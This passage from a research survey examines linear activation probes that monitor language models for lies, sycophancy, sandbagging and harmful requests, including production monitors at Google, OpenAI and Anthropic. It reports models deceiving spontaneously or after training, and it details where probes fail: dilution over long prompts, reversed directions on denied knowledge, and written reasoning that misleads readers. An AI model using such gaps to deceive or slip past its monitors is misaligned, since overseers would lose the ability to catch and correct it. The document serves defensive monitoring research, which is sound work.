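Ying and colleagues built such data for *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. It covers five kinds of truth:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (inferences and simple arithmetic comparisons)
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
- ethical (whether an action is wrong)

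The first four have about 1,200 statements each, half of them true. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the statements, and the team filtered them by hand. The roughly 4,000 ethical examples come from an existing dataset.

The team added two kinds of lying. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model science questions from a standard exam benchmark, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD from Berkeley, and favoured a particular answer. A response counted as a lie if the model abandoned its first answer for the user's. For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement went against the request and counted as the lie. Three earlier tests, covering insider trading, deliberate underperformance (known as sandbagging) and role-played lying, brought the total to ten datasets.

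The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which has a width of 8,192. The team averaged the activations over each response at layer 33 and trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on held-out examples of its own kind. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's examples (0.99 from definitional to empirical truth, for instance) and on most of the earlier tests, but they scored only about 0.55 on the two new kinds of lying. In the other direction, the expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, well below chance.

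The sycophancy result may instead reflect persuasion. If the professor's disagreement convinced the model that its first answer was wrong, the model wasn't lying and the probe was right not to flag it. The model changed its answer in 8.5% of cases, more often when it was less confident. The team repeated the test using only questions the model had first answered correctly and got essentially the same results, which makes persuasion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

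When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all ten datasets, it did about as well on each as the best individual probe. They take this as evidence that a general truth direction exists and that the narrower probes missed it. The result shows that one direction can work for all ten datasets, but the probe was trained on examples of every kind.

A direction like this can exist even if the ten kinds have nothing in common. Suppose each kind has its own direction, perpendicular to the others, along which honest and dishonest responses lie 8 standard deviations apart. Along the other nine, responses vary by the same standard deviation, but honest and dishonest ones have the same average. A probe that uses the sum of the ten directions then separates each kind by 8/√10, or 2.5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.96. On an eleventh kind with a direction of its own, the same probe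 would score 0.5.

The joint probe also cannot rely on literal truth alone, because it has to classify true statements as honest in the empirical dataset and as lies in the expectation-inverted one. Its direction must therefore depend partly on what the user asked for.

The geometry also depends on how developers train a model after its initial training on text. Probes for four kinds of truth (all except ethical truth) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of two Llama models. In the chat versions, the score fell to 0.62 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.59 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Qwen models showed a similar change in geometry, but only with more strongly regularised probes.

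### A cosine that predicts transfer

Ordinary cosines were a poor guide to which probes would transfer. Ying and colleagues replaced them with a *Mahalanobis cosine*, which weights each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, *w*_A is the probe from the training domain and *w*_B is the probe from the test domain. Suppose the test data have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two probes are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Their weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83. The probes differ only along the second axis, where the activations vary little, so they rank most texts in a similar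 order.

The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues attribute the gap to the thousands of directions with little variance, which add noise to the ordinary cosine. In their simulations, the ordinary cosine explained as little as 1% of the variation. They put the effective dimension of their data below 100 in one passage and below 200 in another. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) tests the weighted cosine on more models and layers, and on tasks such as classifying gender. For the truth datasets, its table of weighted cosines matches the table of AUROCs almost entry for entry.

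The fit is so close because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Its numerator is the covariance of those scores, and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. If the probe from the test domain ranks its own texts almost perfectly, a probe whose scores correlate strongly with that probe's will usually rank them well too.

A near-zero ordinary cosine, such as those between correctness probes, therefore doesn't show that two concepts are separate. But we can't use the weighted cosine to predict how well a monitor will do on an unseen kind of lie, because calculating it requires a probe trained on labelled examples of that kind.

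### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions form a spectrum, from directions that work in every domain to directions that work in only one. To find both ends, they adapted INLP, the method that repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction. Their version, *Stratified INLP*, has two stages:

1. Apply INLP to all domains together. This gives directions that work across domains.
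2. Starting from activations without these general directions, apply INLP to each domain separately. This gives directions for that domain alone.

They also added intermediate rounds for groups of domains. According to the main text, they extracted five directions from all domains, three from the four non-ethical kinds of truth, six from definitional, empirical and fictional truth, and then four for each domain. The appendix lists a different sequence for the shared directions (5, 3, 4 and 10). The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. The specific directions were accurate in their own domain and mostly near chance elsewhere.

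Like INLP counts in general, these counts do not measure how many dimensions truth takes up. The main text's sequence yields 14 shared directions and 40 domain-specific ones, but deleting the ten domains' differences in means would remove at most ten directions. Some domain-specific directions may reflect how Gemini wrote the false statements in that domain, since the paper acknowledges that generated data may contain spurious features.

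A second experiment used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. New probes for the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own data, but some no longer transferred to domains where such probes had worked before the erasure. The domains affected depended on which kind of truth was erased. A simple model of these results assigned the most capacity to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to one general direction or to directions specific to a single domain.

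Ying and colleagues also tested whether the directions influence a model's output. They shifted activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along each direction and measured the ratio of the probability of a correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type, for 1,024 factual questions. On average, shifting along the specific directions raised the log of this ratio by 0.05, so the odds of the correct answer rose by about 5%. Shifting along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which would make it a poor match for factual questions. The effects are small, and most change the model's confidence rather than its answer.

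*Rift* (2026) also found a direction that worked better for detecting lies than for producing them. The direction separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but adding it to the activations of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't make the model lie. This doesn't matter for a monitor, which only needs to read the direction.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

Deployed models that deceive usually do so without being instructed to, but instructed lies are much easier to collect. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes on activations from honest and deceptive instructions, then tested them in scenarios where a model deceives to reach a goal, for example by concealing insider trading. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives the probes' AUROCs as 0.96 to 0.999. Goldowsky-Dill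 and colleagues also tried asking the model "Was your last response deceptive?", filling in "No" as its answer, and probing the activations there, which worked nearly perfectly in their tests.

These scores are strong evidence of transfer from instructed lies to some strategic ones. Yet when Ying and colleagues tried existing probes, including this one, on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, the probes failed. The training labels may be part of the problem, because they record the instruction rather than what the model did. Let *h* be the rate at which the model lies under an honest instruction and *q* the rate under a deceptive one. If the two instructions are equally common, the label matches actual lying in a share

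$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-h) + q\big]$$

of cases, as Jayabahu shows. If the model lies 5% of the time under honest instructions and 80% under deceptive ones, one label in eight is wrong. Jayabahu also inserted responses that made no claim about the fact in question. Probes could still tell the two instructions apart, so a high score at that task doesn't establish that a probe detects lies.

*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared spontaneous and instructed deception in both directions, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Some prompts told the model to deceive, while others only gave it an incentive to do so. A language model judged which of the uninstructed responses were deceptive.

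| Training data | Test data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 |

The deception directions for the instructed and spontaneous settings had cosines of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. Luikham interprets this as a shared component, although Azizian and colleagues describe cosines in the same range as near-orthogonal. The difference between the settings mattered more when probes had to identify the type of deception. Probes trained on instructed examples correctly labelled only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. The study covers one model and uses scenarios written by another model, but it suggests that collecting spontaneous examples is worth the effort.

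Lies that a model learns in training are harder to detect than lies it tells on request. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four detectors on prompted lies from 31 open models, and all four improved as the models became more capable. The two activation probes and a detector that uses output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed. Probes can also fail when the format of a conversation changes. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that end on a lie but poorly to longer ones.

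### More flexible probes on four kinds of lie

If single directions fail because deception has a more complicated shape, a probe with more dimensions should do better. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested this on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. The benchmark in the title, Liars' Bench, contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, according to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026). Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes mainly on direct fabrications from another dataset and tested them on four kinds of lie from the benchmark:

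- The model denies or misstates something about itself, such as being an AI.
- It hides that it knows the user's gender.
- It gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context.
- It denies knowing how to do something hazardous.

The table gives AUROCs at about two thirds of the model's depth. The last column averages these with results from an earlier layer.

| Probe | About itself | User's gender | Wrong answers | Denied knowledge | Average, both layers |
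|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (logistic regression) | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Truth and polarity plane | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Quadratic | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Difference in means | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| Follow-up question | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Follow-up question, trained on the target | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

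The two-dimensional probe did almost exactly as well as the linear one, and the quadratic probe did worse. On a second model, Gemma-2-27B, the quadratic probe had a small advantage, at about 0.55 against 0.50. The training data mattered far more than the type of probe. The last two rows use the same follow-up question and kind of linear probe, but training on the target raises the average from 0.41 to 0.93. The information was linearly readable in all four cases, but the transferred probes used the wrong direction.

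For denied knowledge, that direction had an AUROC of 0.13, meaning it usually ranked denials and honest answers in the wrong order. Reversing its sign would raise the AUROC to 0.87 but would make the probe fail on lies about the model itself. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that these denials are connected to the model's safety training, which the fabrications don't involve.

Moustafa and colleagues also trained the linear probe on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. This mixture did not give the best results on any of the four kinds of lie. Ying and colleagues had reported success from joint training, but they tested on the same kinds of lie they had trained on. Moustafa and colleagues tested on new kinds, which is closer to real monitoring.

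### Truth and the expected answer

Jayabahu tested whether a below-chance score, like the one for denied knowledge, shows that a model hides the truth internally. The test used a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, produced a version of Gemma-2-9B that answered rivals falsely on every test.

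Jayabahu trained a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies and tested it on conversations with rivals, where its AUROC at the final layer was 0.006. With allies, the true bit always matches the answer the model should give, so the probe could have learned to read either one. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the same probe had an AUROC of 1 − 0.006 = 0.994 for the answer the model should give.

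A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for the true bit at the same layer. It also had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. The game's prompt also states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. When a model had to infer the bit by comparing two numbers, a mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. However, none of the models in that version deceived reliably.

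This problem has the same form as the one with negation. If *p* now stands for ally or rival, the expected answer is τ*p*, the same product as the polarity-sensitive part of truth. In both cases, a probe trained on data with only one value of *p* can learn either τ or τ*p*. Most truth datasets have this weakness. Ying and colleagues used the prompt "Please tell me a fact" for four of their five kinds of truth, so the true statement was also the expected one. The inverted scores on Liars' Bench may have the same cause, although Jayabahu did not test that.

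Jayabahu also found that training a new probe for each condition can create differences that aren't in the model. Across 14 system prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, newly trained probes had AUROCs between 0.080 and 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single probe reused for every prompt stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one prompt, the new and reused probes were both perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on conversations with rivals the new probe scored 0.080 and the reused one scored 0.986. Two probes can therefore point in different directions because more than one direction fits their narrow training data, even if a single direction would have worked for both conditions.

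### One broad direction or several concepts

The failures to transfer between datasets have two possible explanations. Models may have one broad direction for truth or honesty that is obscured in narrow datasets by features specific to those datasets. Or models may separately represent several things that we call "deception".

If the broad-direction reading is right, a probe should get steadily better at detecting unseen kinds of lie as its training data cover more kinds, until it does nearly as well as a probe trained on those unseen kinds. Some evidence supports this. According to Ying and colleagues, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues, reports that probes trained on more than 40 diverse datasets transferred robustly across tasks, while probes trained on single datasets lost about 25% of their accuracy.

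*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) found a similar effect without more data by restricting probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to a few well-chosen principal components of the training activations. On three unseen deception datasets, these probes did nearly as well as probes trained on the test data. Choosing the components without the test data is hard. When a language model chose them by reading the texts with the highest and lowest scores on each, its choices closed 78% of the gap to the best achievable result on insider trading but only 25% on sandbagging.

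If deception is several concepts, a probe's score on a new kind of deception depends on which kind in its training data the new one resembles. More varied training data helps only if it includes a similar kind, and scores on unrelated kinds stay near 0.5 or fall below it. Azizian and colleagues' results on left-out tasks and Moustafa and colleagues' results with mixed training both fit this prediction better. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) found that some models reliably mislead with statements that aren't false, which a probe for falsehood can't be expected to flag.

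Each interpretation seems right for part of the data. Directions learned from definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth transfer so well between these types that a single broad direction is the simplest explanation. Sycophancy, denied knowledge and expectation-inverted lies depend on how an answer relates to the user or the request, and a direction learned from plain statements of fact often fails to detect them or ranks them in reverse. On a new kind of lie, the evidence so far suggests that such a direction could score anywhere from far below chance to nearly perfect.

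The ten datasets of Ying and colleagues could narrow this range. A researcher could train a probe on one kind of lie, then two, and so on up to nine, always testing on a kind left out of training, and average the scores over many orders. If the average climbs towards the in-domain score as kinds are added, that would support a broad direction that a single probe could monitor. If it levels off well below that score, each new kind of lie will need its own labelled examples, though perhaps not many. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, which concerns false answers rather than deliberate lies, 500 examples from a new dataset were enough to bring a linear probe's average AUROC above 0.70.

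## What a low dimension does and does not buy a monitor

A concept's dimension hardly affects how much computation a monitor needs to run. A low dimension can reduce the number of labelled examples needed to train a probe, if the researcher knows which dimensions to keep. The dimension doesn't determine the rate of false alarms, and checking those can take far more resources than running the probe.

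### Running cost

A probe that first reduces an activation of Llama-3-8B to 80 numbers needs about 330,000 multiplications per token, 80 times the 4,096 of an ordinary linear probe. The model itself needs about 8 billion, so the larger probe adds 0.004% to the computation. If the probe is linear and gives a yes-or-no answer, an engineer can merge the 80 directions into one, as described earlier, and the probe then needs only 4,096 multiplications.

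Suppose a service handles a million texts of 1,000 tokens each, on a chip that performs 100 trillion multiplications per second. Not counting the time spent moving data, the single-direction probe takes 0.04 seconds, the 80-direction probe takes 3 seconds and the model takes 22 hours.

Many monitors pass uncertain cases to a second language model, which takes far more computation than any probe. If that model also has 8 billion parameters, sending it 1% of the traffic takes 244 times as much computation as running the 80-direction probe on everything. Replacing a single direction with 80 therefore saves computation overall if it means at least about four fewer texts in every 100,000 go to the second model. When Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything, and the probe accounted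 for almost none of that cost. An engineer who wants to save computation should choose the probe that leaves the fewest uncertain cases, however many directions it uses.

Rank matters more for storing activations. At two bytes per number, a text of a million tokens produces 8.2 gigabytes of activations at one layer of a model as wide as Llama-3-8B. Keeping 80 components reduces this to 160 megabytes. When Kramár and colleagues worked with Gemini, the activations from their long texts did not fit in their chips' memory, and training on those texts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Compression would help, but components chosen by variance can leave out the concept being monitored.

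### Cover's theorem

A full-width probe has so many weights that it can fit labels that mean nothing. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. For *N* points in *d* dimensions, the number is

$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{j}$$

provided that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. A straight line can reproduce all 8 labellings of three such points. For the four corners of a square it can reproduce 14 of the 16, and it fails on the two in which opposite corners share a label and neighbours differ.

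If *N* is at most *d* + 1, the formula gives 2^*N*, the number of possible labellings. A linear probe has *d* weights and a cut-off, so it can fit any *d* + 1 labels exactly. At width 4,096, a probe can therefore separate any labelling of 4,097 examples. At 8,194 examples it can separate exactly half of all labellings, and the share soon drops to almost zero as more examples are added.

Real training sets are often smaller than this. Abdelwahab and colleagues had about 7,200 training examples for democracy, and a full-width probe could separate practically any labelling of that many points. For ambition, they had roughly 8,300 examples, and the probe could separate about 13% of labellings. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on 3,175 examples. A perfect score on training data of this size is no evidence that a model represents the concept.

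A probe limited to 80 dimensions can separate any labelling of 81 points and half the labellings of 162 points, but almost none of the labellings of 7,200 points. If such a probe perfectly fit thousands of training examples, that would be some evidence that it had found a real pattern, though a test on held-out data is still better evidence.

### How many labels a probe needs

Cover's theorem concerns the training data. To see how dimension affects accuracy on new texts, take two classes whose averages lie a distance δ apart, with scatter of standard deviation σ in each of *D* directions. A researcher estimates the difference in means from *n* examples per class. The estimate is slightly wrong in every direction, and these errors together have a squared length of about 2*D*σ²/*n*. Along the estimated direction, the two classes are separated by about

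$$s = \frac{\delta^2}{\sigma\sqrt{\delta^2 + 2D\sigma^2/n}}$$

standard deviations. The table gives the resulting accuracy for δ = 3, if the scatter is normal and the cut-off lies halfway between the classes.

| Scatter within each class | 5 examples per class | 50 examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| 80 directions with variance 1 each (total 80) | 76% | 90% |
| 4,096 directions with variance 1 each (total 4,096) | 54% | 63% |
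| 4,096 directions sharing a total variance of 80 | over 99% | over 99% |

In the first two rows, every extra direction adds its own noise, so a low dimension reduces the number of labels needed. At full width, the researcher would need about 2,560 examples per class to reach 90%, instead of 50. This reduction depends on knowing, without using the labels, 80 directions that contain the whole difference between the classes. The 80 leading components didn't contain the whole difference for ambition.

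The third row shows the opposite effect. Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky analysed this case in a 2022 theory of learning from a few examples. Their learner averages the examples it has seen of each of two concepts and assigns a new example to the nearer average. For a fixed total scatter within a class, the learner is more accurate when the scatter has a higher dimension, measured by the participation ratio. This is because the errors in the estimated averages point in random directions, and a new example's deviation from its class average is less likely to line up with them when the class is scattered over many directions.

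A low participation ratio is therefore no reason to expect that a few labels will be enough. That depends on how far apart the classes are compared with the scatter along the estimated direction, and a count of dimensions measures neither.

### Reading one feature among many

A monitor also has to ignore everything else in the text. Garg and colleagues calculated how much width this takes. They suppose that a model stores *m* features linearly, that at most *k* of them are active in any one text, and that a probe must recover the strength of each feature to within a fixed error. If the decoder may be non-linear, a width on the order of

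$$k \log(m/k)$$

is enough. With linear probes, a width on the order of *k*² log *m* is enough, and the model needs at least on the order of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*). In both cases the number of features can grow exponentially with width. But doubling the number of features active at once roughly doubles the width needed for non-linear decoding and roughly quadruples it for linear probes.

The square comes from interference. When a probe with vector *b*ᵢ reads feature *i*, every other active feature *j* adds its strength times *b*ᵢᵀ*a*ⱼ, where *a*ⱼ is the vector that stores it. If all *k* contributions have the same sign, each must be smaller than the permitted error divided by *k*. Random directions in *d* dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√*d*, so making the cosines *k* times smaller takes *k*² times the width. At width 4,096, the typical cosine is 1/64. Sixteen other active features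 of strength 1 would then shift a reading by 0.25 if their contributions all had the same sign, and by about 0.06 if the signs were random. The theorem covers the worst text, and most texts cause much less interference.

These results show that far more than 4,096 features can each have a single readable direction in the same activations, so finding one for deception is not a sign that the model represents deception in an unusually simple way. They also help explain what training data a monitor needs. Its probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the vectors that store whatever else appears in real traffic, and training can only achieve this with examples that contain those other things. A cyberattack detector, for example, needs harmless questions about security in its training data.

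Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when the task is only to decide whether each feature is present. Adding a cut-off and a non-linear function after the weighted sum therefore doesn't greatly increase how many features probes can read.

### Rare cases and false alarms

Suppose one text in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among a million texts, 100 are harmful and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct is

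$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

At two minutes per flag, a reviewer would need 336 hours to check them all. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.009% for half the flags to be correct.

AUROC barely reflects this difference. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread, a monitor that catches 90% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 1% has class means 3.6 standard deviations apart and an AUROC of 0.995. One that catches 90% at a rate of 0.009% has means 5.0 standard deviations apart and an AUROC of 0.9998. The second monitor produces about a hundredth as many false alarms, but its AUROC is only 0.005 higher.

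A second stage can filter out many false alarms. If the monitor passes its 10,089 flags to a language model with the same error rates, and the two make mistakes independently, 81 harmful texts and 100 harmless ones remain, so 45% of the final flags are correct. In practice, the monitor and the language model often fail on the same cases. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave false alarms on 14.1% of harmless security questions that resemble attacks, compared with 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. The probe they selected gave false alarms on 6.7% of those security questions.

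In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) report a test with a much higher base rate. They trained a linear probe on one dataset to detect harmful prompts and tested it on ToxicChat, a collection of user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The probe caught 79% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the others, so only 33% of its flags were correct. If one prompt in 10,000 were toxic and the error rates stayed the same, about one flag in 1,600 would be correct.

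Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to different labelling rules. For example, ToxicChat counts a request for bikini wallpapers as harmless, but two more flexible kinds of probe trained on the same data flagged it. A developer whose policy permits such requests would still have to deal with the flags. More directions would not fix this, because the probes learned a different definition of harm from their training data.

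How much trouble a flag causes also depends on what happens next. A monitor that refuses flagged requests can block a legitimate user, while one that sends them for review takes up someone's time. OpenAI's documentation for *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that checks whether AI agents follow their users' instructions. A flag from this system means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and OpenAI warns developers that it can flag legitimate activity.

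### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues' work on cyberattack requests is the most detailed public test of a production monitor. They trained their main probes only on short texts and tested them on other kinds of traffic, including prompts with a harmful request inside a huge amount of code. The long prompts in the harmless test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table gives error rates in percent. The last column is a weighted average over all the tests, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

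| Monitor | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 3.5 |
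| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 2.0 |

The monitors in the first two rows use the same kind of linear probe but combine the token scores differently. The first averages the scores over the whole text, so a harmful request of 100 tokens in a text of 900,000 is diluted by a factor of 9,000. It missed 99.1% of the long attacks. The second keeps a moving average in which each new token has a weight of one half, then takes the highest value anywhere in the text. It missed 1.7%.

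But taking a maximum over a long text creates many chances for a false alarm. If each of 900,000 positions independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the cut-off, the chance that at least one does is 59%. In the test, the false-alarm rate on long prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. It reached 75% on harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

The selected probe avoids both problems fairly well. It passes each activation through a small neural network and then uses ten attention heads, each of which learns how much weight to give every token. The probe computes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest, so the rest of the text doesn't dilute a harmful passage, and a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens. An ordinary attention probe, which computes its weighted average over the whole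 text, missed 87.9% of the long attacks. After training on long texts, it missed only 1.3%, so it already had enough capacity.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well linear probes can perform. Kramár and colleagues also tested their methods on public datasets with Gemma-2-9B, where their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with the 0.944 that earlier researchers had obtained with logistic regression. They suspect that they had tuned their training procedure for larger probes. Their attention probe reached 0.975, so about four fifths of its apparent lead over their linear probe came from how they had trained the linear probe. Poor training could also explain some of the missed short attacks in the table, but averaging is a simpler explanation for the long attacks that the averaged linear probe missed, since combining the scores in a different way recovered nearly all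 of them.

### Adding directions when a case is hard

Oldfield and colleagues tested directly whether a monitor benefits from more directions. Their probe starts with an ordinary linear score for the average activation *z* of a prompt and adds terms of higher degree:

$$P(z) = w_0 + w^\top z + \sum_{k=2}^{5}\sum_{r=1}^{64} \lambda_{kr}\,(u_{kr}^\top z)^k$$

Each term measures *z* along 64 new directions, raises the results to the power *k* and adds them up with learned weights. These terms let the probe respond to combinations of entries. A quadratic probe, for example, can detect that exactly one of two speakers is lying. The researchers train and freeze the linear part first, then the quadratic part, and so on, so stopping after any term leaves a working probe.

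The monitor can stop before computing every term. It first computes the linear score and converts it to a probability. If the probability is close to 0 or 1, the monitor stops there. Otherwise it adds the next term and checks again. On Gemma-3-27B, this performed about as well as always using all five degrees, and on average it took only slightly more compute than the linear probe. But even the full version needs only about 1.4 million multiplications per prompt, compared with roughly 27 billion per token for the model, so stopping early saves a negligible amount of compute.

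The researchers trained on WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safeguards. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flags that are correct and the share of harmful prompts caught. The validation prompts come from the training collection, and the test prompts are separate.

| Model | Linear, validation | Linear, test | Five degrees, test | Gain on test |
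|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.8 | 88.0 | 88.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.8 | 85.5 | 85.6 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.4 | 86.7 | 88.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.1 | 83.2 | 84.5 | 1.2 |

Using up to 257 directions instead of one raised the test score by at most 1.4 points. The linear probe scored 10 to 12 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts, and the five-degree probe's score fell by about as much. For this task, training prompts that more closely resemble the test prompts could improve the score much more than extra directions could.

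Some categories gained more than the average. At layer 40 of Gemma-3-27B, the full probe was almost 10 points more accurate than the linear one on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, the extra directions cut the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 8.0% and raised the share of toxic prompts caught from 79% to 82%. A different cut-off could not have produced both improvements, so the full probe was better at ranking prompts on this new dataset.

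Using one direction per added term did not reliably improve on the linear probe, and Oldfield and colleagues recommend at least 32. If harmfulness were a one-dimensional concept with a simple curved boundary, one direction per term should have been enough. The result suggests that what the linear probe misses is spread over many directions, although difficulties in training such small terms could also explain it.

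Their linear probe also scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini on the same test prompts, with an F1 of 86.9 against 86.6, and it beat four other language models, two of them dedicated safety classifiers. But the probes had learned from tens of thousands of examples labelled under the same rules as the test, while the language models had only a general instruction. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of matching labels more than the general quality of probes.

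### Probes as a first layer

Companies now use probes mostly to decide which cases to examine further. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Activation probes form layer 0, followed by a language model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes an Anthropic system that combines linear probes with external classifiers. It costs a fortieth as much to run as the team's baseline classifier and refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or five requests in 10,000. Even at that low rate, at most a fifth of the refusals could be correct if one request in 10,000 were harmful.

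The newsletter *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares this system with Google's. Anthropic's system applies probes to every layer and checks prompts together with responses for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's system applies them to one middle layer and checks only prompts, for help with cyberattacks. Reading all 32 layers of a model like Llama-3-8B with one direction per layer would take 131,072 multiplications per token, fewer than the 80-direction probe needs at a single layer.

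Research on other concepts also supports simple probes. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts in Google's Gemma 2 models, found that difference in means detected concepts best. Its texts were synthetic, so the result shows that a single direction can be enough under controlled conditions. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* is a better guide to real use, because it tested probes on real conversations. McKenzie and colleagues trained the probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations in which a mistake could do serious harm. In the tests, the probes did about as well as medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

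Probes can also have an advantage over monitors that read text. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) tested ways to predict whether a model that writes out its reasoning will give an unsafe final answer. A linear probe on the activations from that reasoning did significantly better than every method that read the text, including human reviewers and highly capable language models. The probe was accurate even when it saw only the early part of the reasoning. The written reasoning often did not match what the model went on to do, which misled readers.

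### A cheap monitor without a probe

Probes are no longer the only way to check every conversation with little extra compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude, Anthropic's model, assesses each conversation right after it responds. The system adds a short instruction, and Claude writes down whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. The intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory, so Claude only has to process the instruction and write a few tokens.

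On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they aren't directly comparable with the results of Kramár and colleagues, who relied largely on labels from security experts.

According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), self-assessment adds less than 2% to the model's computation. Two percent is nearly 500 times the share that an 80-direction probe adds on Llama-3-8B, but it is still little compared with running a second large model on everything.

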